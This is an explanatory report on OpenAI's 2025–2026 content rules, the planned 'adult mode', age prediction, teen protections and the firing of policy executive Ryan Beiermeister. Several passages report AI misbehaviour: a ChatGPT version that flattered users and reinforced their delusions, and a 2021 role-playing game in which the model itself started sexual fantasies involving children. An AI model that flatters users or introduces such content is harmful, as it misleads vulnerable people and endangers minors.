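OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) justifies the new version as a whole on grounds of freedom, arguing that AI tools increasingly shape public debate and should let people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". Some of the changes came from OpenAI's pilot studies, in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and the proposed rules. OpenAI also tested its models on difficult prompts and found that they followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of May 2024. It attributed most of the improvement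 to better training and some to changes in the rules. It still saw significant room for improvement, so the wording of the Spec is an imperfect guide to what users received.

The February version was stricter than the 2024 draft in one important respect. In the draft, OpenAI told the model never to refuse what it called transformation tasks, such as translating or summarising text the user had supplied, "notwithstanding" the rules listed earlier. Read literally, this would have covered a request to translate a sexual story about a child. OpenAI surely did not intend that, and said its list of rules was not exhaustive. In February it stated that the ban on sexual content involving minors applied to transformations too.

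OpenAI made a more technical change on 12 September 2025. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority so that a model knows which to follow when they conflict. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the top level "Root" and placed it above a second level, "System", which had previously carried equal authority. Nothing can override Root rules in any conversation.

The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had the ban on sexual content involving minors at Root level and the rule against erotica and gore at System level. Users and developers still could not turn off the erotica rule, but OpenAI could presumably relax it in particular conversations, such as those with verified adults, without changing the ban on content involving minors. OpenAI said it introduced the levels to make clear which rules were absolute. It did not connect them with adult mode,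 though an adult setting would have needed some arrangement of this kind.

OpenAI barely changed the wording of the erotica rule, replacing "creative" contexts with "artistic" ones without publishing an explanation. It changed the examples more. For the story on the train, the acceptable answers no longer include a bare refusal. The model now says that it can't write sexually explicit content and offers a version that is "non-graphic but still steamy". OpenAI also rewrote the answer to a request for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher. In February the model only declined, but in October it also offers a story without sexual detail about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences. These answers reflect what OpenAI calls "safe completion", in which a model gives whatever help it safely can instead of only refusing.

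### Images and video

OpenAI loosened its rules most openly in March 2025, when it released image generation in its GPT-4o model. Jang, who led model behaviour, explained the decision in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted at length in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang wrote that OpenAI was moving from "blanket refusals" on sensitive subjects to rules aimed more narrowly at real-world harm. Jang cited humility about how much the company did not know, and said that employees of an AI lab should not be the arbiters of what people may create. Fuller later took a similar view on the *Scaling Laws* podcast, but neither statement is evidence of what Beiermeister thought.

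A precise rule is harder to write than a blanket one, as Fuller had found with his nudity rule at Meta. A blanket ban on pictures of politicians is easy to apply, but if the company allows satire and forbids deception, somebody has to decide whether a realistic picture of a senator asleep in a meeting is a joke or a faked news photograph.

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, a set of rules dated 22 July 2025, addresses this second kind of problem. It prohibits using the tools to defraud or mislead people, including by hiding that AI made a picture. It also bans targeted harassment and intimate images of people who have not consented. The rules deal with consent for pictures of real people, and public figures can fill in a form to opt out. OpenAI's October Usage Policies, which cover all its products, prohibit using a person's likeness without consent "in ways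 that could confuse authenticity". That wording does not rule out an obvious caricature, which fits Jang's approach.

Sora, OpenAI's video service, also needed rules for distribution because it has a feed where people watch each other's videos. A video made within the rules could still do harm if shown to a thirteen-year-old, so the July rules had a separate section on the feed. OpenAI later added protections for teenagers to the Sora app, which it lists in *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. Adults cannot start private conversations with teenagers, and the app does not recommend teenagers' accounts to adults. The app also filters more content for teenagers and turns off endless scrolling for them by default. Most of these measures would be familiar to anyone who had worked on youth safety at a social network, as Beiermeister had at Meta, but no source shows that she proposed them.

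On 6 June 2025, OpenAI also rolled back an update to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, less than a week after releasing it. The update was supposed to improve the length of the model's responses, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags", the alerts that OpenAI's systems raise when material may break its rules. The company did not disclose what kind of content had triggered the flags, or whether the model was really behaving worse. The episode shows that an update unrelated to content policy could disrupt enforcement of that policy, and that OpenAI sometimes found this out only after release.

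### Parental controls and the rules for teenagers

Altman himself announced the main change for teenagers on 16 September 2025. In *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*, Brandom (2025) reports that the new rules covered sexual topics and self-harm. OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to flirt with minors. Altman wrote that the company put safety "ahead of privacy and freedom for teens" because the technology was new and powerful and minors needed significant protection.

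Parental controls followed at the end of the month. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that a parent can link an account to a teenager's if the teenager agrees. The parent can then turn off features such as memory, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. Parents can't normally read the conversations. OpenAI also directs users it identifies as under 18 to a more protected version of ChatGPT, which limits graphic content, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, viral challenges, and extreme beauty ideals.

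OpenAI and the companion-chatbot companies Replika and Character.AI faced lawsuits in the United States over claims that chatbots promoted self-harm or exposed teenagers to sexualised conversations. Vaishnavi J, a youth safety consultant and former head of youth policy at Meta, writes in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) that bad publicity and litigation forced OpenAI to put teen safety on its agenda. J still credits the company for being candid about the conflict between safety, privacy and freedom.

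J mainly worried about how the company would know who was a teenager. ChatGPT has few natural checks on age, such as a credit card requirement, so OpenAI would rely first on software that guesses a user's age. J asked how accurate the software would need to be, given that it could mistake a thirteen-year-old for an adult, and how a family could challenge a wrong guess. OpenAI did not publish an answer with the new rules.

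J also pointed out that a chatbot could obey the rule against flirting and still fail the teenager. A lonely fifteen-year-old who gets a cold refusal may go to a less careful chatbot, while a gentle change of subject might keep the conversation safe. A company that only counts rule-breaking replies would miss the difference, because neither response contains anything forbidden. The point is sound, and OpenAI's later rules partly address it, though J sells advice on this kind of testing and so has an interest in making it sound necessary.

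On 7 November, OpenAI published a set of product rules called the "teen safety blueprint" and urged other AI companies to adopt the same approach. MLex's *OpenAI sets out global ‘teen safety blueprint’ for AI providers, policy makers* (2025) reports that OpenAI also offered the blueprint to governments as a starting point for their own standards.

On 18 December, in the last change of Beiermeister's tenure, OpenAI added "Under-18 Principles" to the Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits OpenAI to putting teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to encourage offline relationships and to treat teenagers neither as children nor as adults. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

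The principles rule out immersive sexual or violent role-play. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, they also forbid first-person romantic role-play, even when the request is fictional, historical or educational. By that wording, a sixteen-year-old studying *Romeo and Juliet* can ask ChatGPT to explain the balcony scene but can't act it out with ChatGPT as Romeo. The rule blocks some harmless schoolwork, which OpenAI evidently preferred to letting users get romantic conversation by calling it homework.

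Until then, OpenAI had applied its teen content protections to users who said at sign-up that they were under 18, and to those whose parents had linked an account. A fourteen-year-old who entered a false date of birth could therefore receive the adult version. Age prediction was meant to prevent this, but in mid-December the company was still in the early stages of introducing it.

### How much changed for adults

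OpenAI generally moved towards fewer refusals for adults and more protection for minors. The texts clearly support the claim about minors. In May 2024, the Model Spec had no separate rule about sexual content involving minors. By December 2025, it had an absolute ban and a set of principles for teenagers. The Usage Policies also gained a detailed list concerning minors.

The evidence on adults is more mixed. Image generation became more permissive, and OpenAI told its models to offer partial help where they would once have refused. But the rules on erotica changed less than OpenAI's language about freedom suggests. At the end of October 2025, an adult who asked for an explicit story was still supposed to get a non-explicit one, as in February. OpenAI had said three times in its Model Spec that it was exploring something more permissive, but it had not yet changed the default.

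Some of the new rules also made ChatGPT more cautious with adults. On 27 October, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, saying that a model should acknowledge a user's distress without endorsing a false belief. It also added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI put this section at Root level, where no user can override it, and applied it even to people who regard ChatGPT as a companion.

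The section bears on adult mode because an erotic chatbot could easily create the kind of attachment it warns against. A consenting adult who returns every night to the same fictional lover may still be withdrawing from other people. The rules did not prevent adult mode, since a model can write a sex scene without encouraging dependence. But OpenAI had committed to discouraging emotional reliance in the same month that its chief executive promised erotica, and its staff would have had to reconcile the two in the product.

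Mistakes about age also became more serious as the adult and teenage versions grew more different. When ChatGPT refused explicit erotica to everyone, a teenager mistaken for an adult lost some protections but still wasn't supposed to get it. If adults were allowed it, the same mistake would make it available to the teenager. In December, OpenAI responded by using the under-18 version whenever it wasn't confident about a user's age and letting adults prove theirs. That helps when the software is unsure, but not when it confidently classifies a fifteen-year-old as an adult.

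## What was adult mode, and why did she oppose it?

Sam Altman announced adult mode in a post on X on 14 October 2025, giving erotica as one example of a wider loosening of ChatGPT's rules. He wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, which made it less enjoyable. Fortune (2025) reported that he also promised an update that would behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI would then allow more in December, "like erotica for verified adults", as it extended its age checks. Butts noted in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT will soon allow ‘erotica’ for adults in major policy shift* that it was unclear what would qualify as erotica.

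OpenAI staff already had a phrase for this principle. Four weeks earlier, Altman (2025) had written in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that they internally called it "Treat our adult users like adults". For example, ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, but it should flirt with an adult who asked. It should also help an adult with a story that depicts a suicide. It would do neither for teenagers. The same argument applies to allowing explicit sexual conversation, though that goes well beyond flirting.

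Altman's announcement of adult mode surprised people at OpenAI. He had given employees no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. He posted it hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on well-being. Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* reports that executives were also surprised. Nobody has reported whether Beiermeister was one of them. In Fuller's account of launch reviews, staff discuss the risks while a product is still in early design. If Beiermeister's team had not yet reviewed adult mode, it had to start after Altman had told the public when to expect it.

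Altman posted again the next day, saying that the first post had blown up "on the erotica point much more than I thought". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that he said OpenAI would still refuse content that harms other people and would respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis. The new freedoms would not "apply across the board", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*, and teenagers' safety would still come before their freedom and privacy.

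Adult mode did not launch in December. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, gave the first quarter of 2026 as the new date. She oversaw the project, according to the news site LatestLY, so she was probably the executive best placed to act on Beiermeister's objections, although no published account describes a conversation between the two. OpenAI shelved the feature in March. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

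### What it would have allowed

Adult mode would at first have let users have lewd text conversations with ChatGPT but not make explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. An OpenAI spokeswoman described the result as "smut rather than pornography". Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT was supposed to keep the steamy story on a train non-explicit. In adult mode, it could presumably have written an explicit version for an adult who asked. Because the feature covered conversations, the user could probably also have role-played the scene with ChatGPT.

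Leaving out images avoided some serious problems. A written scene about a real person can be cruel, but nobody will mistake it for a photograph. O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, describes Civitai, a site for AI-generated art that allowed mature content from the start. Its chief executive, Justin Maier, said that training on such material even made the models better at human anatomy. But people also used the site to make sexual pictures of children and fake pornography of celebrities. Civitai added measures against sexual pictures of children in 2024, and in 2025 it blocked deepfakes of real people, under pressure that included credit card processors and a new federal law. Engagement then dropped. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, also made many fake pictures of real people undressed.

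Limiting adult mode to text does much less to prevent emotional attachment, since people can become attached to a chatbot by typing to it. OpenAI said it would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world. Zilan Qian, a fellow at Oxford University's China Policy Lab who studies dating chatbots, told O'Brien that she expected voice and images to follow if OpenAI took this path.

### The case for it

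Altman argued mainly from freedom. Adults may legally read erotica, so a company that refuses to write it for them needs a better reason than disapproval. OpenAI, he wrote, is "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared adult mode to R-rated films, which adults can watch while society limits children's access. Fuller had taken a similar view in his podcast interview. Altman also tied the argument to AI's growing importance in people's lives. If a large part of the public reads and writes with ChatGPT, one company's preferences limit what all those people can read and write with it.

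Altman's film comparison works better for a short story than for role-play. A film is the same for every viewer and ends after two hours, while a chatbot adapts to one person and is available all night. Qian worried about how this would affect real relationships, since mainstream chatbots already tend to flatter their users. Altman's defenders could answer that adults are free to do other things that may be bad for them. But the comparison also depends on checking ages, as cinemas do, and ChatGPT could not reliably do that when Altman made it.

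Users clearly wanted something like adult mode. Qian's research found about 29 million active users of chatbots designed for romantic or sexual bonding, excluding Character.AI and people who use ordinary chatbots that way. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, cites a Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users, in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use. She also cites the investment firm Ark Invest, which found that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market once dominated by the subscription site OnlyFans, up from 1.5% a year earlier.

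Nearly one in three of the 1,012 American adults surveyed by Vantage Point Counseling Services said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot, which would be more than 80 million people in the United States alone. Qian's count is narrower, but the gap between the two figures is so wide that the survey probably used a loose definition or an unusual sample. None of these studies measured how many people wanted erotica from ChatGPT, and someone who uses a chatbot for company may have no interest in sex with it.

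When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, some users complained that they had lost friends and romantic partners. Almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the older model, which OpenAI eventually restored. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought Altman's very public announcement might have been a signal to these users that the company had heard them. The petition is evidence of risk as well as demand, because people who grieve for a withdrawn model might also become too attached to an erotic one.

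Rivals already offered such chats. xAI had introduced a highly sexualised anime character called Ani, and Replika and Character.AI sold companionship. If adults can get erotic conversation elsewhere, OpenAI protects few of them by refusing and loses their business. Ji thought the company might be trying to keep its existing users while attracting others from specialist services.

Money was probably also part of the case for adult mode. OpenAI was spending more than it earned, and Qian said that erotic content would "bring them quick money" because subscriptions weren't earning much. The Decoder, citing the Journal, says that Altman himself suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. In August 2025, however, when asked on a podcast for a product that might boost growth but conflict with OpenAI's long-term mission, he had replied, "Well, we haven't put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet."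 He did not strictly contradict himself two months later, because text chats are not an avatar. A commercial motive is a good reason to ask for evidence of safety beyond the company's word, though it doesn't make the argument from freedom wrong.

Many critics accepted that adults may read what they like. The businessman Mark Cuban said repeatedly that his concern was children forming emotional relationships with AI without their parents' knowledge. He did not see how OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough", and predicted that parents and school districts would reject ChatGPT before testing whether its safety features worked. Jenny Kim, a partner at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, also questioned how the company would keep children out, and accused it of "using people like guinea pigs".

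### What Beiermeister told her colleagues

Beiermeister raised her objections privately with colleagues. No memo, email or public statement by her about adult mode has surfaced, so the only evidence of her views is a few sentences in the Wall Street Journal that paraphrase unnamed sources.

According to those sources, she opposed the plan to launch adult mode and worried about its effects on users. The American Bazaar reports that she and others at the company were concerned about how it might affect "certain users", but does not specify which. She may have meant people with mental health problems or people prone to dependence, but this is a guess. The Decoder reports that some employees warned of compulsive use, a drift towards increasingly extreme content, and the displacement of real social and romantic relationships. It does not say whether Beiermeister was among them.

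She also thought that OpenAI's guardrails against child exploitation content were too weak. This is a separate problem from keeping teenagers out, and checking users' ages doesn't help with it. A model that refuses all explicit sexual writing doesn't need to establish how old the characters are, but one that writes it for adults does. Suppose a forty-year-old who has proved his age starts a scene between two "students" and, twenty messages later, mentions that one of them is about to turn sixteen. The model has to stop at once, even though no earlier message broke a rule.

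This objection has some support. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child sexual abuse or non-consensual behaviour. OpenAI's rules already banned both, so the difficulty was getting the model to follow the rules.

Her remaining concern was that OpenAI might not be able to reliably keep minors away from adult material, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). She was well placed to judge this because she had worked on youth safety at Meta.

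She opposed the launch, according to published accounts, but it is unclear whether she wanted OpenAI to cancel adult mode or only delay it. Better safeguards could in principle have addressed her concerns about exploitation content and teenagers. But better age checks would not have changed her mind if she thought erotic conversation with a chatbot would harm some of the adults it was meant for. The accounts don't cover how her colleagues replied to her. Other employees shared her concerns, and the outside advisers objected in January 2026.

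### Steven Adler and the ban of 2021

In a New York Times essay in late October 2025, Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, explained why the company had banned erotica. DT Next also ran the essay, under the title *Moral hazard*.

In spring 2021, a prominent customer was using OpenAI's models to run a text-based role-playing game. Adler's team discovered that the stories were quickly turning into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. Both players and the AI initiated these fantasies. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. OpenAI spent months debating how much freedom users should have and then prohibited erotic uses of its models.

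Adler says that he and his colleagues did not object to erotica itself or want to police users' morals. They worried about some users' intense attachment to chatbots, and thought that volatile sexual exchanges could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. They also lacked the tools to manage such use safely. So Adler and Altman hold much the same view of adults' freedom, but they disagree about whether OpenAI had since solved the problems that led to the ban.

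Altman said in his October announcement that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues". Adler replied that Altman had offered little evidence. Landymore reports that OpenAI published some figures that month, including an estimate that about half a million users a week showed signs of psychosis in their conversations. But OpenAI gave no earlier figures for comparison, so outsiders could not tell whether the problem was shrinking. Adler wanted regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters.

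Adler also gave a reason not to take OpenAI's word for it. In spring 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. The company later admitted it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adler says researchers had known about this risk for years and that a test would have cost less than $10 in computing power.

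OpenAI does not appear to have answered Adler directly. The nearest thing to a reply is Altman's earlier promise to treat users in a mental health crisis differently, which depends on recognising them. A fair objection to Adler is that the 2021 episode involved much cruder models, used in an outside company's game where players improvised stories with the AI. Models have since become considerably better at following rules. But that objection doesn't answer Adler's request for comparative figures, which OpenAI could have published regardless of what happened in 2021.

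His argument only partly overlaps with Beiermeister's. The stories about children are an early example of the exploitation content that worried her, and they show that a model can introduce such material without a user asking for it. But his main concern was that users, including adults, would become attached, and a perfect age check would not have reduced that attachment.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

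OpenAI planned to keep teenagers out of adult mode mainly with age prediction. Its *Building towards age prediction* (2025) conceded that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". OpenAI began a general rollout of age prediction on 20 January 2026, shortly after it had fired Beiermeister, so her objections concerned a system still in development or early use.

Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* describes the software as age inference rather than age verification, which requires proof. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. An account that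 is quiet during school hours and asks about algebra homework every evening probably belongs to a teenager, but its owner could be a teacher or a parent.

People who say they are under 18 go into the teenage version, which OpenAI has since renamed (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The software estimates everyone else's age and defaults to the teenage version when in doubt. It can revise the estimate later, so an adult may lose access after months of ordinary use.

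Adults can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company that checks ages for OpenAI. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both. If users submit a document, Persona reads the date of birth and compares the photograph with the selfie. A selfie alone doesn't show a date of birth, so Persona presumably makes another estimate from the face. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once users verify their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on their accounts.

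It is not clear how much proof of age adult mode would have required. Altman promised erotica for "verified adults", which suggests that everyone would have to prove their age. But The American Bazaar reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch the company would rely on age prediction to limit the erotic features to adults. Someone the software confidently classified as an adult might then never have to show proof of age. The difference is very important for teenagers, because the accuracy of age prediction would matter much less if every user of adult mode had to present a passport.

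### Twelve per cent of 100 million

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Around 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the number of minors treated as adults would be:

100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000

This is an estimate of how many minors could have got past the age check, and many of them would never have asked for erotica. If one in ten had asked, the number would be 1.2 million. OpenAI may also have since lowered the misclassification rate, but even at 2%, the software would have treated two million minors as adults.

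OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. Both statements may well be true, and a system that identifies 88% of minors is a large improvement on trusting the date of birth they enter. But being as accurate as other companies' software doesn't make it accurate enough for this purpose, because mistakenly letting a teenager have sexual role-play every night is more serious than mistakenly showing them a gory description.

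The 12% figure supports Beiermeister's concern about the barrier, though it became public two months after she left. It is not known whether she had seen it, or whether OpenAI measured it while she was there.

OpenAI could have reduced the rate at which the software treated minors as adults by making it more cautious. Such software typically estimates the probability that an account belongs to a minor, and the company chooses a threshold above which it applies the teenage version. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 minors and 9,000 adults, a threshold of 50% might result in 120 minors being treated as adults and 270 adults being wrongly restricted. Lowering the threshold to 20% might reduce the number of minors treated as adults to 40, but increase the number of adults wrongly restricted to 1,350.

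Only better software or proof of age can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. OpenAI has not published the threshold it uses or the share of adults it wrongly restricts. Some adults ended up in the teenage version during the rollout. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that they were frustrated and saw the remedy as an invasion of privacy.

Still, mistaking an adult for a teenager is easier to correct than the reverse. An adult in the teenage version will soon notice and can take a selfie to prove their age, while a fifteen-year-old with access to adult mode has little reason to report it. This is a strong argument for a cautious threshold, even if it annoys many adults. Commercial pressure favors a looser one, since those adults include the paying customers for whom OpenAI was building the feature.

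Requiring identity documents from everyone who wanted adult mode would have kept out far more teenagers. But adults would have had to link their legal identity to a service for sexual conversation, and some would surely have refused. Altman had already called identity checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthy trade-off. He expected to use them only in some cases or countries.

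## What is known about why she was fired?

The Wall Street Journal first reported Beiermeister's dismissal on 10 February 2026, under the headline "OpenAI Executive Who Opposed 'Adult Mode' Fired for Sexual Discrimination". Unnamed sources told the Journal that OpenAI had dismissed her in early January, "following a leave of absence". The company told her that the termination was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague.

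She told the Journal, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." OpenAI told the newspaper that she had "made valuable contributions" and that her exit was "not related to any issue she raised" while she worked there.

These statements could both be true, for example if OpenAI's managers sincerely believed a false accusation. Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone, but the Journal does not quote her accusing OpenAI of punishing her for opposing adult mode. OpenAI denies any link with her objections, but its published words neither repeat the accusation against her nor defend it.

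OpenAI denied that the firing was related to "any issue she raised." If she raised adult mode inside the company, as the Journal's sources say, the denial covers it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* is therefore slightly too cautious in saying the statement "strongly implies" that adult mode had nothing to do with the firing. OpenAI has published nothing to support its denial.

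### What the account rests on

Only the two statements come from a named person or company. Beiermeister's denial indirectly confirms that somebody had accused her. The January date, the leave of absence and her opposition to adult mode come from people the Journal did not name. The newspaper presumably judged them reliable, and neither side has publicly disputed the date or the leave. But readers can't tell whether the unnamed sources were her friends, her critics or witnesses to the decision.

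No document from the case is public, including the complaint, any dismissal letter and the findings of any inquiry. OpenAI has not said who looked into the allegation. The alleged conduct and the colleague's name are also unpublished. TechSpot reports that the male colleague accused her himself, while the opening of the Journal's report mentions discrimination against him without specifying who reported it.

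The published accounts do not give the dates or length of her leave of absence, or the reason for it. Townhall's *OpenAI Fires Executive Who Warned About 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired her shortly after she returned to work, but the phrase "following a leave of absence" could also mean that she never went back.

Everything published about OpenAI's motive for firing Beiermeister is inference. Landymore hints at a link with Beiermeister's mentorship programme and quotes the technology journalist Brian Merchant, who joked that technology executives could now fire anyone who "speaks ill of their desire to have sex with robots". Neither Landymore nor Merchant cites anything from inside OpenAI to show why it fired her.

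The day after the Journal's report, the case was cited by Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes attempts in Congress to block state AI laws. In *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), the group writes that OpenAI fired a top safety executive after she warned about adult mode and the safeguards against child exploitation. That order of events matches the Journal's account, but the group omits the discrimination allegation, which was the reason OpenAI gave her.

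### Errors in later accounts

The most serious error is in *Ryan Beiermeister OpenAI Case*, a post by Maverick-jkp on the programmers' site DEV Community, which claims that Beiermeister filed a discrimination complaint in February 2026 and that OpenAI fired her shortly afterwards. In the Journal's report, she is the one accused of discrimination, and her denial makes sense only if someone had accused her. The headlines in the post's own list of references also refer to an executive fired for discrimination. If the post's claim were true, the case for retaliation would be much stronger, because American law forbids employers to punish people for complaining of discrimination.

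Maverick-jkp also describes a termination letter about "cultural fit" and a claim that remains "partially sealed". No such letter is public, and there is no known court case in which a claim could have been sealed. Maverick-jkp also writes that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru was at Google DeepMind in 2020, three years before Google created a division of that name. These problems make the post unusable as a source for what happened to Beiermeister.

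Boa Informação's article about her move to Founders Fund also dates the firing to February. Both writers probably mistook the month of the Journal's report for the month of the firing.

As far as is known, Beiermeister objected to adult mode only in private. TechSpot makes her opposition sound public by writing that she had "spoken out against" adult mode, and compares her with people such as an engineer at the games company Ubisoft who lost his job after publicly criticising its return-to-office policy.

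No reliable account reports that anyone accused her of sexual harassment. Some readers may have understood the charge that way because the Journal used the phrase "sexual discrimination". The usual term is "sex discrimination", which means treating someone worse because of their sex, in areas such as pay, promotion or the assignment of work.

Townhall misquotes her denial as "entirely untrue"; she said "absolutely false", which means the same thing. Its claim that OpenAI fired her "right after" she raised alarms about vulnerable users is a more important problem, because the published accounts place her objections before the firing but don't date them.

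### Misconduct or dissent

The main evidence that OpenAI fired Beiermeister for misconduct is that it gave her this reason. It apparently told her privately when it fired her, so it did not invent the explanation a month later for reporters. Employers also have good reason to act on a credible discrimination complaint from a man or a woman, since ignoring one can lead to a lawsuit. Other OpenAI employees and its outside advisers also had doubts about adult mode, and the reports on Beiermeister do not mention OpenAI firing any of them for it.

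None of this is strong evidence. An employer looking for an excuse would also give that excuse privately first. The other employees who had doubts may have been junior or less persistent, and the advisers did not work for the company. As head of product policy, Beiermeister was probably harder to ignore.

One argument that OpenAI fired Beiermeister for her dissent is that it had a motive, though a motive is not evidence that OpenAI acted on it. Altman had publicly promised adult mode, its launch was already late, and it was likely to bring in money. As a vice president who thought the safeguards were too weak, Beiermeister could have delayed the launch further, or at least embarrassed the executives who went ahead without her agreement. Another argument is that she flatly denies the discrimination OpenAI cited, but people who have discriminated may deny it as firmly as people who have not.

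The timing of Beiermeister's firing, which Townhall calls "suspect", is a fair reason to ask questions, but it would look much the same whether OpenAI fired her for opposing adult mode or for something unrelated. Part of her job was to raise objections to products, so a dismissal in almost any month would have followed one. OpenAI was also preparing adult mode from October 2025 until March 2026, so firing her for an unrelated reason at any point in those five months would still have meant dismissing an opponent of the feature before its release.

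Knowing the order of events would help more than knowing the month. If the colleague complained before Beiermeister objected to adult mode, her objection cannot have prompted the complaint, though executives might still have welcomed a chance to act on it. If he complained afterwards, the accusation could still be true.

Misconduct and dissent could also both have played a part. A company might receive a genuine complaint about an executive, find some substance in it, and fire her when it would only have warned a colleague who hadn't dissented. In that case OpenAI's stated reason would be real but incomplete. Public commentators have mostly overlooked this possibility, perhaps because it doesn't fit the story of a silenced whistleblower or that of a boss who discriminated.

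Several kinds of evidence could help decide between these explanations:

- Dated records of her objections, the complaint, the leave and the decision to fire her.
- The identity of the people who made that decision. A recommendation from an investigator who knew nothing about the argument over adult mode would support OpenAI's account. A decision by the executives responsible for launching it would invite more suspicion.
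- OpenAI's treatment of other senior staff after similar complaints. If it usually gave them warnings or training, it would need to explain why it fired her.
- Messages in which managers discussed her opposition, especially any that connected it with her future at the company.

The colleague's evidence would mainly help establish whether she discriminated against him. That wouldn't settle why OpenAI fired her, because the company could have acted in good faith on a false complaint or used a true one as a pretext.

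### Which laws could have protected her

Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can fire them for any reason the law does not forbid. Executives sometimes negotiate contracts with further protection, but the terms of Beiermeister's are not public. Unless her contract had such protection, OpenAI could in principle have legally fired her for opposing adult mode. To challenge the firing, she would have needed to show that a specific legal protection covered her objections or something else about her case.

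California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI systems, took effect on 1 January 2026, days before OpenAI fired her. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids AI developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules on transparency about such risks. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem.

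Almost nothing she is reported to have said about adult mode fits the definition of catastrophic risk. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, there must be a danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things, none of which covers a chatbot having sexual conversations with teenagers: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

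The single-incident condition would exclude many of the harms from adult mode even if the list were longer. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that a model could risk causing hundreds of deaths at different times and in different ways without meeting the condition. Emotional dependence would likewise harm users one at a time.

It is less clear whether Beiermeister was a covered employee, which means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". One example of such an incident is a theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to injury or loss of property. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition to cover only certain safety staff, or a large share of an AI company's employees. The head of a team that writes rules against weapons development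 might well have qualified. But that status would have protected her only for reports about the listed subjects, and nothing published suggests that she made one.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. OpenAI must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, and send whoever made a report a monthly update. The channel has the same subject limits, so a warning about erotica and teenagers would not have qualified. Otherwise, it would have given a policy executive a useful route to the board when her superiors wanted to launch a product. San Francisco Public Press quotes a critic of the final law who complained that legislators had "winnowed down" the protections to certain people and certain kinds of threat.

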